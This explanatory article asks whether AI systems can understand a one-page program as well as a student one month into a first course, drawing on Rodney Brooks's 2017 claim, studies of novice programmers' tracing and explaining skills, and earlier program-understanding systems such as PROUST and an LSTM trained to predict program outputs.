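# Can AI systems understand short programs as well as a beginning computer science student?

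## The claim and what it compares

In September 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that no AI program could understand a single page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This skill, called program comprehension, is the ability to read a program and work out what it does. Professional programmers depend on it whenever they change code that somebody else wrote. ChatGPT was released five years after Brooks made his claim, and chatbots like it now read and write code every day, so it is worth asking whether the claim still holds and what evidence would show that it doesn't.

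### What Brooks wrote, and why

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and formerly directed computer science and AI laboratories at MIT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which builds robots for factories and warehouses.

The statement comes from an essay about the habits of thought that lead people to mispredict AI. One of the predictions Brooks took on was the "Singularity", the idea that an AI system will one day be better at AI research than people are and will then go on improving itself, helped by ever faster computers, past the point where anyone can foresee the results. Brooks (2017) replied that an abundance of computing power does not mean that programs able to do AI research and rewrite their own code are close. To show the distance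 he described the state of the art in reading code. No existing program could understand a one-page program "as well as a new student in computer science" after a month of their first class. AI that beats people at writing AI was therefore, he thought, a long way off. (He dealt with the other proposed route, copying a brain neuron by neuron, in much the same spirit: about thirty years after researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm, a project to simulate the animal was not yet halfway there.)

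Brooks was describing AI in 2017 and did not predict how soon machines could catch up. In the same essay, he said he believed human-like AI was possible in principle. He did not specify a programming language, a test or a sample program, so anyone checking the claim has to supply them.

The standard is relative to a beginning student's understanding. A page holds perhaps forty or fifty lines of code, and a student who first learned about variables four weeks ago may understand those lines rather badly. Matching that student could be a low or a middling standard, depending on how well beginners understand such code, which Brooks did not say.

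### A six-line program and four questions

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in a definite order. This one, in the language Python, is about as small as an interesting program gets:

```python
numbers = [3, 1, 2]
m = numbers[0]
for n in numbers:
    if n < m:
        m = n
print(m)
```

The first line stores a list of three numbers under the name `numbers`. A name with a value attached is a variable, and the value can change while the program runs. The second line creates another variable, `m`, and gives it the first number in the list, 3 (Python counts positions from zero). The word `for` starts a loop, which repeats the indented lines once for each number in the list. On each pass, the variable `n` holds the current number. If `n` is smaller than `m`, the computer copies `n` into `m`. After the loop ends, the last line prints the value of `m`.

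The values of all the variables at one moment make up the program state. Working out by hand how the state changes, step by step, is tracing, and teachers often have students do it in a table like this one:

| Moment | `n` | Is `n` smaller than `m`? | `m` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | none yet | not asked | 3 |
| First pass | 3 | no | 3 |
| Second pass | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Third pass | 2 | no | 1 |

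So `m` takes the values 3, 3, 1 and 1 in turn, and the program prints 1. Somebody who understands these six lines should be able to answer at least four questions about them.

- What does the program print?
- What is `m` partway through, say at the end of the first pass?
- What is the program for?
- What changes if someone reverses the comparison, so that it reads `n > m`?

Researchers use the term "output prediction" for the task of stating what a program prints without running it. The right answer here is 1. A careful student finds it by tracing the value of `m` through the program. A more experienced reader recognises the pattern for finding the smallest number and picks that number from the list without tracing `m`. Someone who assumes the program prints one of the three numbers, and guesses, has a one in three chance of being right.

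After the first pass, `m` is 3. This is harder to get right by luck or habit because it differs from the final output, which is 1. A reader who jumped straight to the final output may well answer 1 here too.

The program's purpose is to find the smallest number in a list. Readers have to work this out from all six lines together, because no single line shows it. A trace of one run cannot show by itself that the program does the same for other lists. Students can fill in the whole table correctly and still not see the program's purpose.

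With the comparison reversed, the program prints 3 because it now finds the largest number. But 3 is also first in the list, so a reader who wrongly believed that `m` never changes in either version would give the same answer. With the list [1, 3, 2], that reader would answer 1 instead of 3. Coincidences like this are common in tests of program comprehension, for both people and machines, so one correct answer is weak evidence of understanding.

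All four questions assume that the answers come from reading the program. The Python interpreter, which runs Python code, prints 1 every time, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the program. An AI system that can run the code in an interpreter can also get the output without having to work it out from the text. Brooks was comparing machines with a student looking at a page, so the fair comparison is with a system that has to answer from the text.

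### What a language model does with the page

Most of the AI systems that people now compare with Brooks's student are language models. The paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, first appeared in June 2017, three months before his essay, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He adds that he had predicted some "next big thing" in AI for 2023 or later, but had no idea it would be language models.

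A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a bracket. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token it knows is to come next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts the next token well on an enormous body of text, including a good deal of program code.

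This procedure does not execute the six lines above in order, as an interpreter does. If a user enters the program and asks for only the output, the model has to make "1" the likely next token almost immediately. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. For this program, the steps might look much like the rows of the table, and the model would compute each new row from text that includes the earlier ones. The closest human comparison is between a student with pencil and paper and one who must answer at once. Any score, for a model or a student, therefore needs a note of whether written intermediate steps were allowed.

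### As well as a student, or in the way a student does

The phrase "as well as" compares levels of performance, which can be measured by giving students and a machine the same questions about the same programs and counting the right answers. Whether a machine understands a program in the way a student does is a different question, about how each arrives at its answers.

Suppose two readers both say that the small program prints 1. One has traced it, while the other has often seen this loop and knows what usually follows it. They tie on level. If we then reverse the comparison in the program without telling them, the tracer says 3, but the other may recognize the familiar loop and say 1 again. So a difference in manner that doesn't affect the answer to one question can produce a difference in level on the next.

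The disputed sentence in Brooks's essay is about the level of understanding, but the rest of the essay gives a sceptic plenty of material on the manner. Brooks warned against what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. He listed "understand" among the verbs that people apply to machines on the basis of only a small part of what the word means for humans. He also warned against mistaking performance for competence. If a person tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume that the person knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling systems of 2017 produced the same caption but could not answer questions about either.

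A year later, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (Brooks, 2018) turned this into an argument about exams. Because people pass exams in a human way, a pass is good evidence that they have a working knowledge of the subject. Exam designers can take this for granted with human candidates but not with machines, so the exam may not measure the same thing in a machine. Brooks's example is a program that James Slagle wrote for his doctorate. In 1961 it beat MIT undergraduates on the first-year calculus exam, but more than half a century later no program was close to earning an MIT degree.

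This is a serious objection to any headline of the form "AI passes programming exam", but it does not make the comparison hopeless. In the same 2018 essay, Brooks allows that machines "may not have to do things exactly the way we do them", provided that they have the same general competence. He is therefore asking for breadth, which can be tested. Testers can ask a machine all four questions instead of one, use programs that it cannot have seen, and change a symbol here and there. Each of these steps makes a narrow trick less likely to succeed. Such tests will not satisfy somebody who insists that real understanding requires a human-like process, and perhaps no score could, but that is a stronger demand than Brooks made.

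The objection also applies to students, though less strongly. Brooks remarks in passing that "teaching to the test" makes an exam weaker evidence about people. A beginner who has memorised what a minimum-finding loop looks like is in much the same position as the second reader above.

### What Brooks has said about AI and code since

The 2018 essay restated the claim at more length and in stronger terms. Brooks wrote that AI systems that could read, debug and improve code were "not even in the same galaxy", and he illustrated the point with two short pieces of C code. He also argued that a system that really understood such code would be so useful that every programmer would already have it built into their editor, and nobody did. That was reasonable evidence in 2018. But widespread adoption of such a tool wouldn't show that it understands code, because programmers may adopt it just to save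 typing.

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Brooks argued in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that models of this kind cannot reason and have no model of the world, and that people impressed by them were again mistaking performance for competence. He was less critical of their use for code. He recalled Greg Brockman of OpenAI describing in 2021 how he would ask an early version about code he wanted to write and get ideas for which libraries (collections of ready-made code) to use. The ideas could be wrong as long as they led him to the right area. Brooks concluded that unreliable advice is better than none when a smart person is there to check it.

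Brooks himself had a worse experience when he asked ChatGPT for help moving a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to Apple's M1 chip. In his 2023 account, ChatGPT gave him a perfect explanation for the older Macintosh and a completely wrong one for the new machine. His January 2026 scorecard describes what looks like the same episode, but with a different failure: ChatGPT named library functions that did not exist. In both accounts, ChatGPT failed to recall facts about Apple's software, which is little evidence of whether it could have followed a page of code it was given.

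The scorecard is also where he gives AI the most credit. He wrote that coding assistants had developed rapidly over the past year or so, no longer gave programmers the same sort of trouble, and were real progress in a field that was "high impact, but narrow". He attributed this to builders constraining and controlling what the models do, and doubted that more training by itself necessarily makes them better. He still held that a language model learns which word is likely to come next, and that its output sounds like an answer but isn't necessarily accurate.

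Brooks has said less about this elsewhere. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he still listed the confusion of performance with competence among the causes of the excitement about generative AI. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reviewed the dated forecasts that he scores publicly every year. None of them concerns programs that read or write code, so his yearly scoring has never covered the 2017 statement. His August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, is about how slowly new technology spreads and does not discuss program comprehension.

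He does not return to the comparison with the student and the one-page program in any of these posts from 2023 to 2026, either to withdraw it or to defend it. He praises coding assistants for being useful to people who can already program. That does not withdraw the comparison, because a tool can be very useful to those people and still be worse than a beginner at saying what `m` is after the first pass.

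## What beginning students can do with a short program

Beginning students often get questions of this kind wrong. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how novices handle code, often by analysing their answers in end-of-course exams. In one such exam, students earned about a third of the marks for tracing a loop almost identical to the one in the six-line program. The lower such scores are, the easier it is for an AI system to match Brooks's student.

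### The computer a student imagines

To fill in the trace table for the six-line program, a reader has to know what the computer does when it reaches `for`, `if` or `=`, and in what order. Teachers call this simplified picture of a running computer the notional machine. *Notional Machines*, a textbook chapter from Kansas State University, describes it as an idealized computer that combines features of the hardware and the programming language. *Programming Paradigms and Beyond* (Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2019) defines notional machines as "human-accessible operational semantics". Operational semantics are exact rules for how each kind of instruction changes the program state, and "human-accessible" means that a person can apply them by hand. For `m = n`, the rule is to look up the value `n` has at that moment and store it under the name `m`, replacing whatever was there. A reader can apply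 this rule without knowing where in the computer's memory the value is stored.

These rules aren't written in the program. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* points out that it is far from obvious what code does just from looking at it, and that a programmer has to know many of the things that matter. A student who hasn't learned a rule may borrow one from elsewhere, such as school algebra. Suppose a student reads `m = n` as a statement that the two will stay equal. In the six-line program, the computer carries out that line on the second pass, setting `m` to 1. This student would expect `m` to become 2 when `n` does on the third pass, and would say that the program prints 2.

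That is a misconception, a stable false belief about how the language works. Unlike a slip of attention, it produces the same wrong answer whenever the same situation comes up. Here is another example, which concerns the word `and`:

```python
numbers = []
if len(numbers) > 0 and numbers[0] > 5:
    print("starts big")
else:
    print("does not start big")
```

The list is empty, so `len(numbers)`, which counts its items, gives 0. Python evaluates the left side of the `and` first and finds that 0 is not greater than 0. Two conditions joined by `and` can't both be true once one of them is false, so Python skips the right side. Evaluating it would have stopped the program with an error, because `numbers[0]` means the first item and an empty list has none. The program prints "does not start big".

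A student who believes that the computer always evaluates both sides of an "and" will predict an error. The belief is reasonable, because people usually work out both numbers before they multiply them, and Java has a second form of "and" that does evaluate both sides. With the list [7] or [2], this student gives the same answer as one who knows the rule. Their answers differ only for an empty list, so a teacher who never asks about one will probably not discover the mistake.

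### From writing programs to reading them

Much of the research on how students read code followed a study in which they did poorly at writing it. In *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001) asked 216 students at four universities, who were finishing their first one or two computing courses, to write a small calculator program. In one version, the program had to work through a sum such as `2 + 3 * 4` strictly from left to right. Another version added brackets, and a third used a notation that puts the operation after its numbers, as in `2 3 +`. Students had 60 or 90 minutes, and the teachers who set the tasks thought a student at the end of the first year could do the hardest version in about 90. The average score was 22.89 out of 110.

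Programs were marked on their style and on whether they ran, gave correct results and caught badly formed input. One university scored far above the others, and McCracken and colleagues warn that differences in marking or motivation might explain this. The low average is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The students may have been unable to plan a solution, or they may not have understood well enough what individual lines of code do, in which case planning wasn't the main problem.

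Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, set out to check the second explanation by taking writing out of the test. They gave students in seven countries twelve multiple-choice questions about loops and arrays (an array is much like the list in the six-line program). Some questions asked for the value of a variable after the code had run. Others stated what the code should do and asked for the missing line. Most of the students were at or near the end of their first semester of programming. The 556 students who received all twelve questions got 60% of them right on average, but the average hides a very wide spread:

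| Score out of 12 | Share of students | Average correct in this group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 27% | 89% |
| 8 or 9 | 24% | 70% |
| 5 to 7 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 to 4 | 23% | 24% |

Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so the lowest group as a whole did no better than chance. These figures may slightly overstate how well beginning students do. One institution supplied more than half of the students, and without it the top group shrinks to 20% and the bottom group grows to 29%.

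In one question of medium difficulty, the code compares two arrays, {1, 2, 4, 7} and {1, 2, 5, 7}, and counts the numbers that appear in both. It works backwards from the end and stops before the first position, so it counts 7 and 2 but misses 1. The correct answer is 2, which 65% of students gave. The most common wrong answer was 3, which a student would get by recognising the general idea but not checking where the loop stops.

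Lister and colleagues also recorded students thinking aloud, though only 17 of the recordings for this question were usable. Eight came from students in the top group. All eight traced the code carefully and got the right answer, but none of them mentioned, while working it out, that the code counts matching numbers. A student in the next group settled on 3, which was wrong, and then remarked that the code "pretty much counts similar digits in the arrays". In these recordings, getting the output right and stating the code's purpose did not always go together.

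A question with a `return` inside a loop was harder, with only 42% answering correctly. `return` gives back a result and ends the function (a named, reusable piece of code) immediately, so the loop's remaining passes never run. Many of the interviewed students thought the loop would continue. Lister and colleagues found this belief across institutions and countries, which suggests it doesn't come from one teacher's bad explanation.

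Some wrong ideas are less stable. One student got the first four questions wrong because he kept confusing a position in an array with the number stored there. He then noticed his error and answered five of the remaining eight correctly, including some of the harder ones. His total of five out of twelve understates what he understood by the end.

### Pencil marks and practice

The students were allowed to write on the question paper. Lister and colleagues examined the papers of 56 students and found that answers were right about 75% of the time when the student had written down a variable's changing values, compared with 50% when the page was blank. Blank pages accounted for 256 of the 672 possible answers. A fifth of students left the page blank for the array-matching question, but over half did so for a harder question about loops inside loops, where they arguably had more need to write.

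Writing things down may not account for the full difference of 25 percentage points. Careful students may be more likely to write, and a student with no idea how to begin has nothing to write.

Practice may have helped too. Students at the institution that supplied the questions had received a pool of practice items, including a minor variation on question twelve, the last and hardest. Of these students, 67% got question twelve right, compared with 38% elsewhere. The gap fits Brooks's remark about teaching to the test, though some of it may have other causes. The test counted towards the final grade at that institution, while some of the students elsewhere were volunteers with little reason to persevere to the last question.

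Lister and colleagues thought that the students in the middle, who scored between 5 and 9, understood loops and arrays, since they answered some of the questions correctly. They thought these students either could not reliably get through a long chain of steps or could not reason reliably about which line was missing. One wrong value early in a trace can make the later values wrong too.

### Tracing a loop and saying what it is for

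*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the exam papers of 38 students at the end of a first semester of Java. One question used a near copy of the six-line loop. A variable starts at 0, and the loop goes through an array, copying each number into the variable if it is bigger than the current value. Students had to say what the code returns for {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and for {20, -10, 6, -2, 0}. The answers are 5 and 20, the largest number in each array. On average, students earned 32% of the marks.

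The same students had learned the basics. They earned 88% on short pieces of code with only assignments and a single condition, and 91% for matching programming terms to the lines of a program. Their scores dropped when the code included a loop. They averaged 48% on the two loop-tracing questions, even though one of the loops only summed whole numbers up to a limit.

Students also had to explain code "in plain English" in the exam. Answers to this type of question earn more marks for stating the purpose of the whole code, such as "it finds the largest number", than for describing each line. The pieces of code in this exam added up an array, printed a square of asterisks, and did a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The students averaged 40% on these questions, although they had seen model answers to similar ones and knew what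 earned marks.

They did worse still at diagnosing faults. They had to explain why half a page of code ran but sometimes stopped with an error, and answer a second question of the same sort. The average mark was 25%. Some of the difficulty may have come from the particular errors, because explaining them required knowing how Java handles arrays and objects as well as being able to follow the code.

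Even three lines can be enough to defeat many students. Venables, Tan and Lister (2009), in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, report an exam in which 32 students, also at the end of a first semester, had to state the purpose of this fragment:

```
c = b;
b = a;
a = c;
```

One fragment swaps the values of `a` and `b`, using `c` to store the old value of `b`. Of the 32 students, 14 received full marks on it and 16 received only one point out of four. Yet 18 could explain a longer fragment that uses nested conditions to print the largest of three numbers. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to how hard a program is for a beginner, which is a problem for a standard that specifies only that the program be one page long.

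Other groups have done much better. In *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (2009), Lister, Fidge and Teague studied 146 students at the end of a one-semester Python course. They included only students who had done well on three easier questions, so the scores below describe the more capable part of a class.

| What the code does | Task | Students who got it right |
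|---|---|---|
| Subtracts every number in a list from 100 | Trace | 86% |
| Finds the last position where the second of two lists has the larger number | Trace | 64% |
| Finds the remainder of a division, using a function that calls itself | Trace | 92% |
| Finds the length of the longest name in a list | Explain | 61% |
| Checks whether a list is in order | Explain | 71% |
| Removes the negative numbers from a list | Explain | 75% |
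| Cuts or pads a text to a given length | Explain | 88% |

Even in this selected group, only 59% traced all three programs correctly and only 38% explained all four. Lister, Fidge and Teague recall an earlier study in which academics given the question about a list in order almost always summarised what the code does as a whole, while some students had described every line correctly without saying what the lines do together.

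Students' skills in tracing, explaining and writing code tend to go together. Of those who traced at least two of the three programs correctly, 78% could explain the order-checking code, compared with 33% of those who traced just one. In the exam that Lopez and colleagues analysed, marks for tracing loops and explaining code together accounted for 46% of the variation in marks for writing code. Venables, Tan and Lister found that students who traced badly rarely wrote good programs, and that only some of those who traced well did.

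Five of the 146 students were exceptions who explained most of the programs correctly after tracing only one of them, although Lister, Fidge and Teague wonder whether these were shrewd guesses. They think most students need some minimal competence at tracing before they can explain code, and some at both before they can write it systematically, after which the skills improve together. They reject the idea that students must master each skill before starting the next.

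These correlations come from exams at single institutions and depend on the particular questions. But they explain why a teacher can learn something about a student's general programming ability from a few tracing questions. Brooks's argument about exams implies that a machine's abilities need not be correlated in the same way.

### Students reading a language model's code

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that gave beginners code written by Code Llama, a language model for programming. Beginners are increasingly likely to see code of this kind. The participants were 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one introductory Python course and no further computing course. Each student did five tasks, making 160 in all.

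Each task began with a short description of what a function should do and an example. The student had to say what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw a function that Code Llama had written for the problem and had to say what it would actually return for the same inputs. The researchers warned that the two sets of answers might differ. By design, half of the functions were faulty.

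One problem was to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the results. Given `bag` and `tea`, a correct function returns `aet` and `gab`. One faulty version reverses every word again after sorting, so it returns `tea` and `bag`. A student who understands the description but doesn't follow the code to the end will answer `aet` and `gab` for both versions.

The students correctly predicted all three outputs of the code in 52 of the 160 tasks, or 32.5%. They did better with the descriptions, getting all three answers right in 59% of tasks. They also did better on the code when they had got the description right, but still failed 58% of the time. Two correct outputs out of three counted as a failure, so the 32.5% isn't directly comparable with the 60% average on the twelve multiple-choice questions, where each question counted separately and guessing could help.

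Students mentioned unfamiliar Python more than any other obstacle. Eighteen of the 32 had met features they did not know, such as the notation `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Thirteen did not understand a ready-made function that the code used. Seven had trouble with something more basic. One of these seven thought that a function calling itself must be a mistake, and answered that every input would produce an error. This student had a misconception, whereas those who did not know `[::-1]` were missing notation that a teacher could explain in a minute.

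Students also did significantly worse on the faulty functions. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same output for the code as they had given for the description, when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work as described. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces. That may be part of the explanation, but no comparison group read human-written code, so the experiment can't show that machine authorship mattered. Students in the 2004 study made a similar mistake on code that no AI system had written, when they answered 3 to the array-matching question.

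Sixteen students, half the group, noticed that something was wrong with a piece of code but couldn't predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description. They would get no credit for this if only correct outputs were counted, although finding the fault is arguably more useful than predicting the output.

### After one month

None of these studies tested students four weeks into a course. The exams came at the end of a semester, and the students who read Code Llama's functions had already finished the course. The least advanced students in the 2004 study were halfway through their first semester. Among the students interviewed for that study, those learning C++ had less experience than those learning Java, but even they had been programming for an average of 0.3 years, or between three and four months.

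Students after one month would almost certainly do worse on the same questions. Many would not yet have learned about arrays or functions, and the class would still include people who will drop out before the exam. They might do quite well on a page that used only what they had learned so far. The high marks for simple assignments and conditions suggest this, but those marks also came after a whole semester. Brooks did not say whether his page was limited to what the student had been taught. If it wasn't, the standard is much lower.

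There is also little evidence on how well beginning students understand longer programs. Nearly all the tracing and explaining questions use fragments of three to about twenty-five lines. Three of the questions that Lopez and colleagues analysed used a page or more of code, but none asked what the code does. Students averaged 91% on matching terms to lines of the code, 88% on putting missing lines back into a program they had already used in the course, and 66% on finding places where the code broke Java's grammar. A reader can spot a grammatical error, for instance, without knowing what the program does.

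So Brooks's student has no known score, and a machine can only be compared with somewhat more experienced students on somewhat shorter programs. A machine that clearly outscores students at the end of the course would very probably beat students after one month on the same code, but one that scores below the end-of-course students might still match the one-month student. The result also depends on which students in a class the machine is compared with. On the twelve questions from 2004, a machine that guessed at random would have scored about as well as nearly a quarter of the class, while one that matched the top quarter would have needed to get 89% right.

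## Program-understanding systems before language models

An interpreter runs the six-line program correctly but cannot report that it finds the smallest number, or that a programmer who typed `n > m` probably meant `n < m`. Brooks must have meant understanding that also covers a program's purpose and faults. Researchers had been trying to build systems with some of this understanding since the 1970s, and one of those systems worked on just the kind of page he described.

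### PROUST and the Rainfall Problem

In the early 1980s, W. Lewis Johnson and Elliot Soloway of Yale University built PROUST, a program that found and explained bugs in beginners' Pascal programs. It took in a student's program with no syntax errors and a description of the problem the teacher had set.

In *PROUST*, Johnson and Soloway (1983) argue that a bug is a mismatch between a program and what its author intended, so their system needed a description of what the program was supposed to do. In one example, the program should average the numbers a user types in, stopping at 99999. The student's program reads one number and then, inside the loop, adds 1 to it instead of reading another. If the user types 99997, the program averages 99997 and 99998. Adding 1 to a variable is normal, and the line before does it to count the numbers. Johnson and Soloway suspect that the student overgeneralised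 from the counter, assuming that adding 1 to the input would give the next input. PROUST reported that this line would not read a new value and that the student needed a `READ` statement there.

The main test was the Rainfall Problem. Noah types in each day's rainfall and then 99999 to finish. The program has to reject negative amounts and print the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. One faulty solution contained the following lines, given here in Python, in the part of the loop that handles valid amounts:

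```python
if rain == 0:
    valid = valid + 1
else:
    rainy = rainy + 1
```

After the loop, the program divided the total rainfall by `valid`. PROUST analysed it roughly like this:

1. It took a goal from the problem description, here counting the valid days.
2. It looked up a plan for that goal, meaning a standard way of achieving it in code. The counter plan sets a variable to 0 before the loop and adds 1 to it on each pass.
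3. It searched the student's code for matching lines. It found `valid = valid + 1`, but under a condition that the plan did not include.
4. It tried to explain the difference with one of its 15 transformation rules. This rule covers programmers who put a copy of the same step in each branch of a condition, which is odd but correct. The rule predicted a second copy under `else`, which was missing, and another rule allowed PROUST to treat a missing copy as a slip.
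5. It looked for a rival explanation. The student might have wanted to count dry days and rainy days separately and add them up later. In that case the addition was missing, and `valid` was standing for both the dry days and all the valid days.

PROUST ranked bugs by severity and preferred the explanation that assumed the milder ones, so it reported the slip. The program's output is the same under both explanations, but they call for different advice. In *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors*, Johnson and Soloway (1984) generalize this into an argument against working backwards from what a faulty program does, because beginners' programs vary so much and usually contain several bugs.

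PROUST reported eleven faults in one 49-line solution, including four variables with no starting value, a main loop that never read a new number, a check for negative amounts that was outside the loop, and a second loop that ran forever. The students whose exams Lopez and colleagues analysed did badly at explaining faults in shorter code, but unlike PROUST, they had no description of a familiar problem to work from.

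### How well PROUST worked, and where it stopped

Johnson and Soloway ran PROUST on 206 students' first syntactically correct attempts at the Rainfall Problem. It gave a complete report on 137 (67%). Those programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST found 419 (94%), and it also reported 32 that did not exist. It withheld a full diagnosis of the remaining third because Johnson and Soloway thought no advice was better than bad advice. The often-quoted 94% therefore applies only to programs that PROUST's own checks had marked as understood.

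These are the developers' figures. *Intelligent Computer Assisted Instruction (ICAI)* (1986), a review for the US Army by the Center for the Study of Evaluation at UCLA, cites slightly better figures from a later test, but points out that nobody had reported checking whether the plans PROUST attributed to students were the ones the students had in mind. The evaluators also found few significant effects on learning. Their strongest criticism was that PROUST worked on only two problems, when people would expect a human tutor to handle more.

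PROUST was narrow because, for each problem, somebody had to describe the goals in advance and supply the plans that beginners use, including the bad ones. Adding plans also made the matching harder, because more of them could fit the same lines. Johnson and Soloway expected that PROUST would always have trouble with very unusual bugs, plans that nobody had foreseen, and ambiguous programs that only a conversation with the student could settle. They had already tried a simpler system, MENO, which they reported "failed miserably". It looked for known bugs without considering the rest of the program.

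PROUST also had an advantage over Brooks's student, because it was given a description of what the program was supposed to do and never had to work out the purpose from the code.

### The Programmer's Apprentice

The Programmer's Apprentice, a long-running MIT project associated with Charles Rich and Richard Waters, aimed to build an assistant for people who could already program. *Understanding Lisp Programs Towards A Programmers Apprentice* (1974), an early paper, describes the main parts: a knowledge base of plans, descriptions of what each segment of code should achieve, and "purpose links" between segments. In the six-line program, a purpose link would connect `m = numbers[0]` to the loop, because the comparison needs a starting value. A system that recognises the whole arrangement can identify it as a search for the smallest item.

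Unlike PROUST, such a system doesn't need a description of one particular exercise. But it can only name arrangements already in its library, and human readers learn much about a program's purpose from clues outside the arrangement. *Program Comprehension* (1995) notes that these clues are often in variable names and comments, which are informal and tend to be out of date, so fully automatic tools could use only the formal text.

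In his 2018 essay, Brooks tested how names affect a reader's understanding of code. He wrote one line of C that reverses a list, replaced the meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One wrote test programs, which kept crashing, and could only guess that the code walked through a list. The other guessed that it reversed the list and confirmed this by simulating the code in his head and on paper. Both found the code straightforward once Brooks restored the names. He complained that debugging systems rarely try to understand names and instead treat them as anonymous symbols.

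### Facts about every possible run

Other tools ignore a program's purpose but establish facts that a trace cannot. Static analysis works out what must be true of a program without running it. For the six-line program, it can establish that `m` always has a value before the comparison uses it, if the list is not empty. Many of these tools are conservative. AdaCore's *GNATprove Limitations* describes cases in which GNATprove, a tool that checks programs in the language Ada, may report that one value depends on another when it does not. AdaCore calls such an analysis sound but less precise, because it reports every real dependency but also some false ones.

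Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and follows each branch separately. For the list [x, y, z], the first pass compares x with itself and changes nothing, which leaves four paths:

| Second pass | Third pass | Program prints |
|---|---|---|
| y is smaller than x | z is smaller than y | z |
| y is smaller than x | z is not smaller than y | y |
| y is not smaller than x | z is smaller than x | z |
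| y is not smaller than x | z is not smaller than x | x |

In every row the printed value is the smallest of the three, so the table proves that the program is correct for every list of three numbers. A tool can analyze the version with the reversed comparison in the same way and find that the two versions agree only when all three numbers are equal, which is a more complete answer to the question about the changed symbol than most students could give.

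But the number of paths doubles with each extra item, and a list of 40 numbers has about 550 billion. To cover lists of any length, somebody has to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that `m` is the smallest number the loop has reached so far. It holds after the first pass, and if it holds after one pass it holds after the next, so it holds at the end. Proof tools can check an argument like this, but often a person has to supply the invariant and state what the program should do. Brooks considers writing such statements more painful than writing the program, and even more prone to bugs, which is why hardly anyone does it.

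### What the halting problem rules out

Brooks also appeals to a limit on what computers can determine about programs. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

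The result concerns a single method for all programs, so it still allows correct answers about many particular ones. The six-line loop, for example, stops because it visits each number once and the list is finite. An analyser that may answer "don't know", as PROUST in effect did for a third of its programs, also avoids the contradiction.

People are no better off when a program is hard to analyse. Here is a loop that a student could meet in the first month:

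```python
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The loop halves `n` if `n` is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. If `n` starts at 6, it becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the loop stops. Any careful beginner can trace these steps, but professional mathematicians failed for decades to determine whether the loop stops for every positive whole number.

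Brooks also cites Marvin Minsky's 1967 warning that even for a computer with very little memory, settling some questions about its programs could take longer than the life of the universe. The warning concerns the worst case, and most programs in a first course are far from it. Brooks says that programmers manage with heuristics, experiments and mental simulation, which fall short of proof. A machine could use the same methods without contradicting Turing's result, so the result gives no reason to rank the student above the machine.

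### A neural network that learned to predict outputs

By 2017 there was also a quite different approach, in which a network learned from examples instead of using rules that people had written. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one character at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. It saw programs and their final outputs, whereas researchers later trained models on the intermediate steps as well. Nobody told it what `+` means or that 7 comes after 6. This is one of the programs:

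```python
j=8584
for x in range(8):
    j+=920
b=(1500+j)
print((b+7567))
```

The right answer is 25011. A generator built such programs at random from addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignments, conditions and loops. Because the network could read the text only once, Zaremba and Sutskever left out nested loops and kept the number of passes through each loop small, along with one of the numbers in each multiplication. Their printed examples are at most about seven lines long. None has a purpose that a reader could state, so the task tested only output prediction.

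Gradually raising the difficulty of the training programs sometimes worked worse than starting with the hard programs. The best results on these programs came from combining a gradual increase with a random mixture of easy and hard ones.

Zaremba and Sutskever scored the network by the character, and gave it the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next one. They warn that accuracy would almost surely be lower if it had to produce the whole answer without this help. In their examples of ten of the simplest programs with four-digit numbers, the network with the best training method got 47 of 55 characters right, or 85%, but only four of the ten complete answers. Two of those four programs just print a number that already appears in their code.

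In all six wrong answers, the first and last digits are right and the errors are in between. For 5997 − 738 the network gave 5229 instead of 5259, and for 9891 − 4715 it gave 5196 instead of 5176. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the inputs and the first mostly on their rough size, while the middle digits depend on carrying and borrowing correctly. Ten examples can't prove much, but the pattern fits Zaremba and Sutskever's concern that a network could score well by adding column by column and ignoring carries, or by memorising sums of two-digit numbers. They did not know how far their network relied on memorisation, because the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs.

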